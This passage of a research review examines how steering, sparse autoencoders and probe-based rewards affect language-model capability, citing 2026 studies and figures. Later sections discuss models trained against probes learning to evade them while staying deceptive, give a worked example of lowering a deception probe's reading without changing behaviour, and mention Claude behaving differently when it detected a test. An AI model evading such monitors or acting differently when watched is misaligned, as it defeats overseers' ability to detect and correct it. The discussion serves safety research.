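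On one reasoning task, steering beat prompting and roughly matched fine-tuning. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can judge if an argument is logically valid without being swayed by how believable it is. In English, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 95.0 with steering, 98.6 with fine-tuning and 81.7 with a step-by-step prompt. Steering scored slightly higher than fine-tuning in other widely used languages (85.4 against 84.6) but lower in languages with little training text (65.3 against 70.1).

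### Interpretable features are not always the useful ones

People often justify SAE steering by saying that features humans can understand should also give them good control. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested this with 90 SAEs in three models. It counted an SAE as interpretable if a language model could describe the SAE's features and then use those descriptions to predict which texts would activate each one. It measured usefulness with the steering score from *AxBench*.

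The SAEs' interpretability was only weakly correlated with how well they worked for steering. Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.30. Assuming no ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

To find the features that steer best, Wang and colleagues then strengthened each feature and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Selecting the features with the largest changes improved steering scores by an average of 53 per cent over the best earlier selection method. When they judged SAEs by these features, the correlation between interpretability and usefulness disappeared, and in some cases became negative.

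This weakens the 2023 ranking's assumption that findings are riskier the more they explain how networks work. A developer who wants a stronger model can search directly for directions that raise a score, without knowing what they mean. The tests steered models with up to 9 billion parameters towards concepts, so the result may not hold for reasoning.

### Effects on other abilities

A vector that improves one ability can damage others, because features overlap. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, steering made models ignore what an argument was about. The same vectors sharply reduced scores on tests of factual knowledge, while scores on formal logic were often less affected. The models remained fluent at the best steering strengths, about 0.4 to 0.6 on the paper's scale, but were much less fluent at 0.8 and above.

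In *AxBench*, every increase in strength made models worse at following instructions, whichever steering method the team used.

Li and colleagues found that steering LLaMA-7B with the vectors and strength chosen for TruthfulQA raised its MMLU score from 35.7 to 40.2 per cent and slightly improved its results on two other sets of factual questions. They suspect that MMLU benefited because its format resembles that of TruthfulQA. But steering made Alpaca noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its loss from 2.56 to 2.92. Stronger steering also made LLaMA-7B decline to answer more often.

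Newer benchmarks test whether steering damages a model's other abilities. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests steered models on MMLU and three other general benchmarks unrelated to the behaviour the vector is meant to change. Studies that report only maths scores don't show how much a model has lost elsewhere, which matters to anyone who wants to use one steered model for everything.

### Finding abilities that a model does not show

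Safety evaluators can use the same methods to look for dangerous abilities that a model doesn't show in response to ordinary prompts. The gap Li and colleagues measured between LLaMA-7B's activations and its answers is a small example of a hidden ability, and the maths results show that much more can stay hidden in base models. Evaluators who try steering as well as prompting get a better estimate of what a determined user could do with the weights.

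Steering is also useful when a model behaves differently because it detects a test, as Claude did in Gurnee and colleagues' blackmail experiment.

A failed attempt at steering proves little, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong examples, layer or strength. A successful attempt is more informative, but a strongly steered model may behave in ways that no real user would encounter. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, so evaluators who publish working steering vectors for a public model may help the people they are trying to guard against.

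## Sparse autoencoders for choosing training data

Since 2025, several groups have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to choose which examples a model trains on and in what order. Unlike steering, training changes the model permanently. The groups report better maths scores or shorter training, mostly in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, even though Hobbhahn and Chan had thought sparse coding comparatively unlikely to advance capability.

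### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. *SAEPO* (2026), which uses an SAE to work out which tokens of an answer deserve credit during reinforcement learning, gives the standard form. In slightly simpler notation, it is

f = σ(E(x − b))

x̂ = Df + b

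Here x is the activation, f is the list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the reconstruction. E and D are the matrices of the encoder and decoder, b is a list of constants, and σ is a function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(f) is usually the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes them.

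Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If b is zero, the SAE can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two features, or with a strength of 5 on the third. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so with λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.7 and 0.5. Training therefore favours the description that uses one feature.

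The penalty also makes the SAE set the strengths of the features it uses slightly too low. In the example, a strength of 4.95 gives a loss of 0.4975, slightly less than the loss for the exact value of 5. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two alternatives to the penalty. A Top-K SAE keeps only the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps a strength only if it exceeds a threshold learned in training.

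### Describing a dataset by its features

To describe a training example, a researcher runs it through a model, encodes the activation at each token with a sparse autoencoder, and records a summary of each feature's strength across the tokens, such as the maximum or average. The result is a list of thousands of numbers, most of them zero.

Which examples to choose depends on the developer's goal as well as this description. Suppose two maths problems both activate a feature for percentages and a third activates one for geometry. A developer who wants variety would choose the geometry problem and one of the percentage problems, while one who wants a model to practise percentages would choose both percentage problems.

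*Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) selects 1,000 or 3,000 varied examples from a set of 52,000 instructions, and tests the same selection method with two SAEs. The choice of SAE made little difference. On the strictest measure, the models trained on 1,000 examples scored 24.2 and 23.7 per cent with the two SAEs, and those trained on 3,000 scored 29.8 and 31.6 per cent.

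A developer can also write new examples for features that the existing data miss, as in *Less is Enough* (2026). The paper argues that ordinary clusters of similar texts can hide such gaps. For example, if percentage and probability problems fall into the same cluster, a dataset with only probability problems seems to cover both. But its proof assumes that SAE features are the correct list of what the data should cover, so whether covering them produces a better model has to be tested by training one.

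### Training on examples that activate a useful feature

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Insight to Action*, look for features that help a model succeed at a task and then choose the examples that activate them most. Their method, interpretability-guided data selection (IGDS), has three stages:

1. They run a chat model on sample tasks and keep the features that are active in at least 80 per cent of them at a chosen token, such as the colon after "Solution".
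2. They amplify each remaining feature by adding its contribution to the activation a second time, and measure how much the model's performance changes.
3. They score each training example by how strongly it activates the best feature at that token, and fine-tune the base model on the top half.

The second stage uses a form of steering to test whether a feature matters. In Gemma-2-2B, amplifying a single feature raised accuracy on school maths problems by 12 percentage points. The method then used that feature to select half of a pool of 93,700 maths examples.

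The table gives the percentage of 500 competition problems that each model solved in at least one of eight attempts. The other methods select data by how well the model already predicts it, how difficult its instructions are, or how varied it is.

| Model | Before training | All data | Random half | Best rival half | IGDS half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2 | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
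| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 45.0 | 40.8 | 37.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.7 | 60.8 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 61.1 |

The 17.4 per cent gain highlighted in the abstract is Gemma-2-2B's relative gain over training on all the data, from 32.2 to 37.8, or 5.6 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B the gain is 0.3 points, which is one or two problems out of 500, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show whether so small a difference is reliable. IGDS also beat training on all the data in translation and summarisation, but the relative gain was 1 per cent or less in five of those six comparisons.

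Shi and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-8B gained little because they had SAEs for only seven of its 36 layers. But they had SAEs for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which gained only 0.8 points. A simpler explanation is that the larger models had less to gain from better data.

The Gemma result also depends on using very few features. When the team scored examples by the best five features instead of the best one, accuracy fell to 31.8 per cent, slightly below the accuracy from training on all the data.

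Selecting the maths data for Llama took 2.5 hours, less time than two of the three rival methods. This excludes the time needed to train the SAEs. Public SAEs existed for Gemma and Llama, but the team had to train its own for Qwen. That took about a week per layer on one H100 processor, or roughly 49 processor-days for all seven layers. A developer would have to train the SAEs once per model, and could then reuse them for other tasks.

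### Choosing and ordering problems for reinforcement learning

Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, use SAE features to organise maths problems for reinforcement learning. Their method, SAERL, works with GRPO, in which a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the attempts that earned more reward than the others. SAERL makes three decisions before training starts:

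- Which problems to keep: the team measures how training on each problem would change a small model along the SAE's feature directions. It keeps problems with a strong effect and drops those whose effect resembles that of a stronger one. It also keeps the problems that the small model always fails.
- When to use them: a simple regression predicts each problem's difficulty from its SAE features, after training on 3,000 labelled problems. The easier problems come first.
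- Which to train on together: each batch of 128 problems comes mostly from one of ten groups with similar features, with eight problems exchanged with another group.

As an example of the first decision, suppose that three problems have effects of (6, 8), (3, 4) and (5, 0) on two features. The first two point in the same direction, so their similarity is 1 and SAERL drops the second, which is weaker. The third has a similarity of 0.6 to the first, so SAERL keeps it if the similarity limit is 0.9. In the experiments, SAERL kept 44,510 of about 103,000 problems.

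On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SAERL raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 49.5 to 52.6. The best rival method, which uses the dataset's difficulty labels to put easy problems first, reached 50.6. SAERL reached a target score in 310 training steps instead of 537, or 42 per cent fewer. The same arrangement of problems also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 60.0 to 61.9, but the best rival reached 61.4 on that model.

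An earlier version of the paper, *Guiding LLM Post-training Data Engineering with Model Internals from Sparse Autoencoders*, reported a 3.00 per cent gain in average accuracy and 20 per cent fewer steps. That version used a different method, which filtered problems with a probe for quality. The reduction in steps also depends on which methods are compared, because the target score for each benchmark is the lowest final score among them.

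Two more solved problems account for 1.1 points of the 3.1-point gain in accuracy. Both are on AIME24, one of the six benchmarks, which has only 30 problems. The main results count an AIME24 problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, and SAERL raised that score from 30.0 to 36.7 per cent. When Jing and colleagues instead averaged over all eight attempts on every benchmark, the gain was 2.2 points and the reduction in steps was 30 per cent.

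The comparison of computing time is also incomplete. Choosing the problems took 32.6 processor-hours, against 61.7 and 277.4 for two other methods, but training the two SAEs took another 468 hours on similar hardware. Jing and colleagues treat this training as a one-time step and point out that others can now use public SAEs, but these don't always work as well. When the team ordered and grouped the problems with an SAE for a Llama model, the average score was 50.4, compared with 52.5 for an SAE from the Qwen family.

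### What Resa's one-dollar training leaves out

An SAE can also help train a model without choosing any data. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, used one to draw out reasoning in a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

1. They gave the model questions with correct answers but no reasoning, and trained an SAE on the activations from one of its middle layers.
2. They inserted the finished SAE into the model, so that the later layers received its reconstructions instead of the original activations.
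3. They trained a LoRA edit to keep the model's predictions with the SAE close to its predictions without it.
4. They removed the SAE and kept the LoRA edit.

The resulting model averaged 48.1 per cent on six maths and science benchmarks, compared with 48.2 per cent for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues report that their method keeps over 97 per cent of the performance of reinforcement learning. They say training takes about 20 minutes and costs about one dollar, less than a two-thousandth of the usual cost.

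The dollar covers training both the SAE and the model. It doesn't cover evaluation, which cost four dollars, the paper's other experiments (which bring the total to $436), or DeepSeek's earlier work. DeepSeek had distilled the starting model from its R1 reasoning model, and it scored 41.2 per cent before any of this training. That was already 85 per cent of the score of the model trained with reinforcement learning. It is fairer to compare the gains over the starting model, which were 7.0 points for reinforcement learning and 6.9 for Resa.

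Even this may be too generous, because the reported scores come from the best of several copies of the model saved during training. In one run on a different dataset, the reported score was 49.0 per cent, but the ten saved copies averaged 44.6, which recovers only about half of the gain from reinforcement learning. The models trained with reinforcement learning were also scored on their best copies, but when results vary this much, choosing copies by their test scores favours lucky ones.

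It is also unclear whether interpretable features explain the gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers lowered the score to 39.0 per cent, so inserting the SAE mattered. But when Wang and colleagues tried each layer in turn, the best model (49.4 per cent) came from a layer where they had found no reasoning features, while the layer with the most reasoning features gave 47.7 per cent. They argue that feature counts and scores follow a similar pattern across the model, which is weaker evidence. A better test would replace the SAE with something that distorts the activations equally but has no meaningful features.

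### Qwen-Scope

The most direct sign of interest from a leading developer is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on its own models. It covers every layer of seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Each SAE has 16 or 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, and at most 50 or 100 features are active at a time. To keep training stable, the team discarded extremely large activations, which were especially common at the first token, where attention sinks also form.

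The team presents the SAEs as tools for developing models and demonstrates several uses:

- Correcting outputs: when a model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, the team found a highly active feature for Chinese and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English.
- Choosing benchmarks: the competition problems in MATH activate 63 per cent of the features that GSM8K's school problems activate, while GSM8K activates only 10 per cent of those for MATH. A developer who already uses MATH may therefore not need GSM8K.
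- Preparing safety data: the team used features to detect toxic text and to write examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests.
- Further training: the team penalised features for the wrong language during fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, it amplified features linked to repetition to produce examples of endlessly repeated text, so that the model could learn to avoid it.

Language mixing and endless repetition are failures of reliability, so fixing them makes a model more useful without giving it a new ability. The work on benchmarks fits Hobbhahn and Chan's third path, in which a tool speeds up development. Across 17 benchmarks, a measure of redundancy based only on SAE features had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with one based on the test results of 26 model versions. A developer could use the SAE measure, which takes less compute, to decide which tests to shorten during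 a training run.

All seven models are public, but they existed before the team trained SAEs on them. In its abstract and introduction, *Qwen-Scope* presents the uses as demonstrations and does not claim that SAEs helped train any released model. Alibaba could easily start using SAEs in training, since the team that made the tools also trains the models and has already used its own research on gated attention in Qwen3-Next.

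### Whether simpler descriptions of the data work as well

Using an SAE is worthwhile only if its features lead to better choices of training data than methods that need less compute. The obvious alternatives are the model's raw activations and text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent each text's meaning.

Jing and colleagues also tested raw activations in place of SAE features on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where plain reinforcement learning scored 49.5. Selecting problems by their effect on raw activations raised the score to 50.8, compared with 52.4 using SAE features. For ordering and grouping, raw activations scored 50.3 and SAE features scored 52.5, though two AIME24 problems account for half of that difference. Raw activations therefore gave nearly half of the gain that SAE features gave in selection, and about a quarter of the gain in ordering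 and grouping.

*Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of images, suggests that the rule for choosing training examples can matter more than the features it uses. It compares SAE features with ordinary image features under the same standard selection rule, and the SAE features gave better results in five of six tests. When the task was to choose 10 per cent of a set of bird photographs, they raised accuracy from 31.6 to 32.7 per cent, still below the 35.6 per cent for a random choice. A new selection rule then added another 10.2 points.

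Neither Shi and colleagues nor Jing and colleagues compared their methods with text embeddings, so their results don't show whether a developer needs an SAE. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses OpenAI's text embeddings as a baseline for analysing and searching datasets, but doesn't train models on the data.

The gains may also shrink in larger training runs. Shi and colleagues cite research suggesting that, at scale, data selection methods often do little better than random choice. In tests, both their method and SAERL improved larger models less than smaller ones. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, so these studies provide little evidence about frontier models.

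### Finding unwanted properties before training

Developers can also use SAEs to remove harmful examples before a model learns from them. The Qwen team tested this on toxic text in 13 languages. It measured how much more often each feature was active in toxic texts than in clean ones, selected the features with the largest differences, and flagged any new text that activated at least one of them. With features from each model's best layers, the F1 score in English was above 0.90 for both models tested. (F1 combines the share of toxic texts found with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and 1 is perfect.) Using only a tenth of the labelled examples to select the features preserved about 99 per cent of the performance.

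Features found in English also worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. A developer who relied on these features would miss more toxic text in those last three languages.

A probe might do this job better. In *AxBench*, linear probes detected concepts much more accurately than single SAE features did, and the Qwen team's method needs labelled examples just as a probe does. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses them to find differences between two datasets without specifying those differences in advance. A developer could use this method to compare a new dataset with a trusted one and notice, for instance, that the new one contains far more flattery.

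SAEs can also show which safety examples are missing from training data. The Qwen team listed features related to safety, found those that its existing examples did not activate, and had a language model write examples for them. It kept only the new examples that activated the intended feature. The team measured accuracy by how often a model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Training on 8,000 ordinary safety examples gave an accuracy of 71.75 per cent, and training on 120,000 gave 78.75 per cent. Training on 4,000 ordinary examples and 4,000 written for missing features gave an accuracy close to that for 120,000 ordinary ones.

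This substantially benefits safety, but a developer could use the same procedure to write examples that improve a model's mathematics or programming.

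## Probes used as rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning requires a number that rates each answer, and a probe can supply one. A developer who trusts a probe can therefore reward a model for answers that score well on it, even though the 2023 proposal placed probes among the less risky findings. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes this way in February 2026. Its method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), trains a model to make fewer false claims and to correct the ones it makes.

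### How the probes find and grade claims

A program can check the answer to a maths problem instantly, but checking a statement about someone's life takes an expert or a language model with web search. Reinforcement learning needs so many of these checks that either option becomes slow and expensive.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the checks with probes. They started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a public Google model with 12 billion parameters, and Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, listed the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and checked each one twice with web search. It rated 65 per cent of the about 5 million claims as supported and 23 per cent as unsupported, and left the rest undecided.

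The team trained four probes on Gemma's activations, using labels from Gemini. The system works like this:

1. The first probe marks the words in an answer that make a checkable claim.
2. The second estimates the probability that the claim is false. In the final tests, the system intervened when this probability exceeded 0.7.
3. In a separate prompt, Gemma chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the flagged claim, and writes a short continuation that does so.
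4. The third probe grades retractions and the fourth grades corrections. Each estimates the probability that the response properly deals with the error.

In one example, Gemma wrote that Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times, partly as a coach. It then added that he had won seven titles, all as a player.

The reward is the grade from the third or fourth probe multiplied by the original Gemma's scores for legibility and relevance. A response with a grade of 0.9 and a relevance score of 0 therefore gets no reward, which makes it harder to get a reward for nonsense that the probe happens to grade highly. Because good retractions are easier to learn than good corrections, the team also adjusted the reward to keep the two near a ratio of 40 to 60.

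The probes grade a response using the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text. They don't use the activations of the model being trained, so that model can change its grade only by writing different text.

### What training alone achieved

Goodfire reports 58 per cent fewer hallucinations, as measured on 999 test prompts. This figure includes the effect of running the probes while the model answers, inserting its corrections into the text, and choosing the best of 32 possible responses to each flagged claim. For every 100 false claims the original model would make, the reduction breaks down as follows:

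| Source of the reduction | False claims removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Inserted corrections make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with individual false claims | 13 |
| Total | 58 |

The trained weights alone would therefore give a reduction of 10 per cent. Much of the rest does not require reinforcement learning. The reduction was 31 per cent when the trained model's corrections were left out of the text, and about the same when the original Gemma ran with the probes and its own corrections were inserted. Training thus accounts for roughly half of the full result. Choosing the best of 32 responses added little.

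The running probes detected 56 per cent of the trained model's false claims. Of those detected, the model corrected 22 per cent, retracted 36 per cent and mishandled the other 42 per cent. It therefore corrected only about 12 per cent of all its false claims (0.56 × 0.22) and retracted another 20 per cent.

A model can also reduce its errors by making fewer claims. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as it did before training (63.4 compared with 63.6). With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1, about 7 per cent fewer than before training, which could explain a small part of the reduction in errors.

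RLFR made the model more reliable at one kind of task but did not raise its general ability. Its score on GSM8K maths problems rose from 72.3 to 73.0 per cent, and its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini graded the final results with much the same procedure that produced the training labels, so Gemini's mistakes could make the method look better than it is. The team checked samples by hand to guard against this.

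### Cheap rewards for tasks that are hard to check

Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818. Using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much.

The comparison leaves out the labels that the probes learned from. Gemini checked claims in batches of ten, so checking 5 million claims twice took about a million requests. How much a developer saves overall depends on how many rewards the training needs for each label. Suppose that every judgement by Gemini costs c, that the probes need L labels, and that training needs N rewards:

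cost with Gemini = N·c

cost with probes = L·c + N·c/90

The probes are cheaper once the number of rewards (N) is about 1 per cent larger than the number of labels (L). If training needs ten times as many rewards as labels, the probes cost 1.11 units and Gemini costs 10, so Gemini is nine times as expensive. That ratio approaches 90 only if the training run is very long or the developer reuses the probes many times.

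Savings like these could help make models more capable. Reinforcement learning has worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and developers would like to use it to train models to plan research, argue a legal case or write clearly. If probes could grade this work, developers could run far more of this training for the same money. Prasad and colleagues also suggest using the method to shorten code and reasoning without reducing performance, which would make models cheaper to run.

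A probe can't entirely replace the labeller, because somebody still has to check enough examples to train it. It learns to imitate the labeller's judgements, so its own are cheaper but no better. A probe also works only if the model already represents the relevant property. Gemma's activations contained information that the model could not put into words. When the probes chose the best of 256 responses to each flagged claim, their choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than when Gemma chose by rating the same responses from 1 to 10.

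Using a probe as a reward is not entirely new. In the discussion of Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), a participant pointed out that the reward models used in RLHF are often language models with a linear layer on top, so they are basically probes on the final layer. RLFR's probes are much smaller than a separate reward model and rely on features Gemma already has. But the paper's main comparisons are with Gemini and with Gemma's own ratings, not with an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels, so it is hard to say how much of the saving depends on interpretability.

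Other ways of training on a model's internals have improved accuracy directly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), another study from Goodfire, trained a classifier to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. In the training images, every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, a common treatment for it, and nobody else had one. The classifier learned to detect the drain. When patients were divided into four groups, by whether they had a collapsed lung and whether they had a drain, its accuracy was only 33.3 per cent in the group where it did worst.

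The team then had an AI agent pick out SAE features that did not look like evidence of the disease. When they penalised the classifier for relying on these features, its accuracy in the worst group matched or exceeded the 56.0 per cent that ordinary training reached on balanced data. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. This kind of gain still matters because the method corrected a mistake that the training labels could not reveal.

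### Robots that scored higher and did no better

A model can also earn more of an internal reward without getting better at its task. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026), a negative result presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested SAE features as a reward for a simulated robot. The features looked promising because they distinguished between tasks and between phases of a task, and were associated with success in a small pilot.

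At each stage, the system compared several short sequences of actions and chose the one with the highest reward from the features. This gave much higher rewards than choosing at random, but the robot completed only one of four tasks. It also completed only one when the system chose at random or used random features. The unmodified robot model completed all four, and the researchers' sampling procedure without the reward completed three.

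With only four attempts, the difference between three successes and one could easily be chance. The experiment also used the reward only to select actions, not to train the model. Even so, it shows why an increase in the reward is poor evidence of improvement. RLFR's grading probes had a much firmer basis because they learned from more than 500,000 responses that Gemini had graded for success or failure, whereas the robot's features came from an SAE, which is trained without any information about whether the robot succeeds.

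### Intentional design

RLFR is the first demonstration of a larger plan that Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, described in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (Goodfire, 2026). At present, a model learns whatever is in its training data, wanted or not. For example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. McGrath wants to split each training update into parts with readable labels, so that a developer can keep the maths and discard the slang.

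Simply removing the pirate directions from the update doesn't work, because the model learns another way to represent the slang. McGrath's principle is "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to change each weight). Under this principle, a method should make the desired behaviour easier to learn than a workaround.

McGrath presents this mainly as a way to align models, but he also expects gains in capability. A developer could explain in words what was wrong with an answer and turn the explanation into a targeted change to the model, so training would need fewer examples. He predicts "a dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement for the same increase in computation, but says current techniques shape only fairly simple behaviours. He also says that Goodfire is not trying to build a general superintelligence and wants to help people learn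 from specialised scientific models.

### Losing an independent check

Many AI safety researchers have called training against a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". They hope to use interpretability as a final test of models trained by other means. A model trained against a probe may learn to evade it and stay deceptive, which is the same concern Hobbhahn and Chan had about published tests for deception. A probe not used in training would give better evidence of whether the model is deceptive. RLFR gives developers a commercial reason to train against probes.

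In the discussion of Nanda's post, one critic argued that training on a model's activations removes the last remaining check on the model. A developer who trains only on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and one who also trains on that reasoning can still check the activations. The critic also expected companies to adopt any such technique that seemed useful unless someone had already shown that it hid bad behaviour, and thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

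Nanda disagrees that the technique should be off limits. All training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no basic reason to allow measures based on behaviour but forbid those based on internals. He doesn't know whether using internals to train leading models would be good overall, but he thinks researchers can find out only by trying it. Some goals may be much easier to specify with internals, which might reveal, for example, whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was in training.

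Nanda also thinks the danger depends on the method and its purpose. If the probe stays fixed, researchers can probably train a new one afterwards and use it to check the model. If developers keep retraining the probe and training the model against each new version, they may end up with a model that no such probe can read. He admits that retraining would probably also make the technique work better.

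Nanda guesses that using a model's internals purely to improve capability would harm auditing much less than using them to make the model safe. He would have little concern about rewarding a model for neater code or for adapting to a user's language and culture, presumably because an auditor looking for deception doesn't rely on the features for code style. If he is right, the uses that damage safety checks least could be the ones that add most to capability, so we can't reliably infer one effect from the other. Some uses serve both purposes. For example, training a model not to cheat on its tasks makes it more useful, but Nanda thinks it could also make deception harder to detect.

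Finally, Nanda questions how much of a check would be lost. He doesn't yet trust any lie detector based on a model's internals, and he considers companies' use of interpretability in their safety reports experimental.

McGrath accepts that the conflict is real and proposes using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must be fast because they run constantly, but a developer needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once, so testing can use slower methods. For example, developers could use SAEs in training and AI agents that investigate a model's internals in testing. He concedes that the separation is weaker if all the tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts. He told critics that he would endorse using such techniques in a leading company's training run only if this problem had a strong solution.

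### Two ways to lower a probe's score

Whether training hides what probes detect depends partly on what the model is able to change. Fel and colleagues split the effect of penalising a probe's score into two parts:

change in penalty = effect of writing different answers + effect of changing the activations behind the same answer

The first part changes behaviour, but the second can lower the probe's reading without changing behaviour. Suppose a probe for deception uses the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a deceptive answer has the activation (2, 1), which gives a reading of 2. Training could move the activation to (2, −1.5), where the reading is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0. If the later layers adapt to the change, the answer can stay just as deceptive.

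RLFR removes the second part, because the probes read a frozen copy whose activations depend only on the text. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the copy, but Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this. When they ran the grading probes on the trained model's activations, the probes chose successful responses about as often as with the frozen copy. That comparison used a single training run, and the team warns that more training could change the result.

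*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a 2026 study by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, deliberately left the second part in and calculated changes to the weights directly from the probes' scores. It compared fixed probes with probes that the researchers kept updating as the model changed. With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. With updated probes, the answers became much less harmful.

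The same approach made Qwen3-14B more honest. Its score on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

The researchers then trained new linear probes on the finished models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the new probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 at detecting harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. They scored 0.98 and 0.99 at detecting dishonesty, compared with 0.99 before. This is evidence against Nanda's fear about updating probes, at least for small models and fairly short training.

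But the probes specified only what to avoid, and some of the new behaviour was odd. The models almost never refused a harmful request outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other responses, especially from one model, were garbled.

Fel and colleagues studied the same harmlessness problem and got a better result by running probes on a frozen copy of the original model than by continuously updating them. Harmfulness was lower at the same level of general performance, and the trained model was easier to monitor. The two studies seem to differ on whether to freeze the probe because they froze different things. In the Zurich and Tübingen study, the probe was fixed but the model it read kept changing, so the model's activations could shift in ways the probe didn't detect. Fel and colleagues froze the whole model that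 the probe reads.

Fel and colleagues also trained language models not to cheat on tasks. When they updated the weights by backpropagating through the probe's score, cheating fell, but the original probe became much less reliable. A new linear probe could still detect cheating.

In the image experiments, linear probes failed more seriously. A bird classifier had learned to rely on the background, and one method modified a middle layer to erase the background information that linear probes could read. The original linear probe then scored 0.44 and a new one 0.59, both close to guessing. But a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes could read the background again within two layers. An auditor who used only linear probes at the modified layer would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

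This was an erasure method rather than a reward, and the team knew where to look, but it shows that the critics' worry is realistic. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models kept the unwanted behaviour and evaded probes not used in their training. It also cites evidence that the outcome depends on how good the detector is, how strong the training pressure is, and how tightly the developer limits other changes to the model.

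In these studies, retraining a probe usually made it work as a check again. Goodfire ran several of the most favourable experiments and has a commercial interest in the results, though the researchers in Zurich and Tübingen reached a similar conclusion. The largest study used models with 32 billion parameters. Leading models go through much more reinforcement learning and may also be better at evading a probe.

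### Whether large developers would adopt it

Nanda thinks there is no immediate danger or benefit, because leading companies have highly optimised training systems and adding model internals to them would be "a massive pain". He expects companies to do it only if the gains are major and the idea has strong internal support.

Others in the discussion thought he was exaggerating. One asked why a company couldn't run a probe on each finished answer and add its score to the reward. Someone conceded in reply that this version would be only fairly annoying. They said the company would have to read the activations while the model writes, or run the answer through the model again, and that any added complexity is a risk in an expensive training run. They thought regularly retraining the probe would be harder. Another participant estimated that adding the probe would take a few days at most and that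 retraining it would not be very difficult either.

RLFR supports the view that probe-based rewards will be easy to adopt. Goodfire's account, also titled *Features as Rewards*, describes the reinforcement learning as standard and the source of the reward as the main innovation. The probes grade finished text using a frozen copy of the model, so the method doesn't interfere with how the model being trained updates its weights. Goodfire demonstrated it on a model with only 12 billion parameters, but training with reward models already requires a similar step in much larger systems.

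Critics also asked who would pay Goodfire for this work if not the leading AI companies. Nanda doubted that those companies would be good customers, because they could rediscover a useful method themselves. He guessed that a leading company would pay at most about $25 million for such a method, and that businesses adapting public models were a more likely market. McGrath also called the leading companies terrible customers, but he did not rule out selling to them. He said it might make sense to sell a technique with a limited capability gain, such as reducing hallucinations.

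Goodfire has published its method, which matters more for capability risk than its list of customers. Any developer can now read how the probes and rewards work, how the team trained the model and roughly what it cost. No leading developer appears to have reported using probe rewards like Goodfire's to train a released model. As with model editing, outsiders would have trouble telling if one had done so without reporting it, because the finished model can run without the probes.

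## How often interpretability methods have improved models

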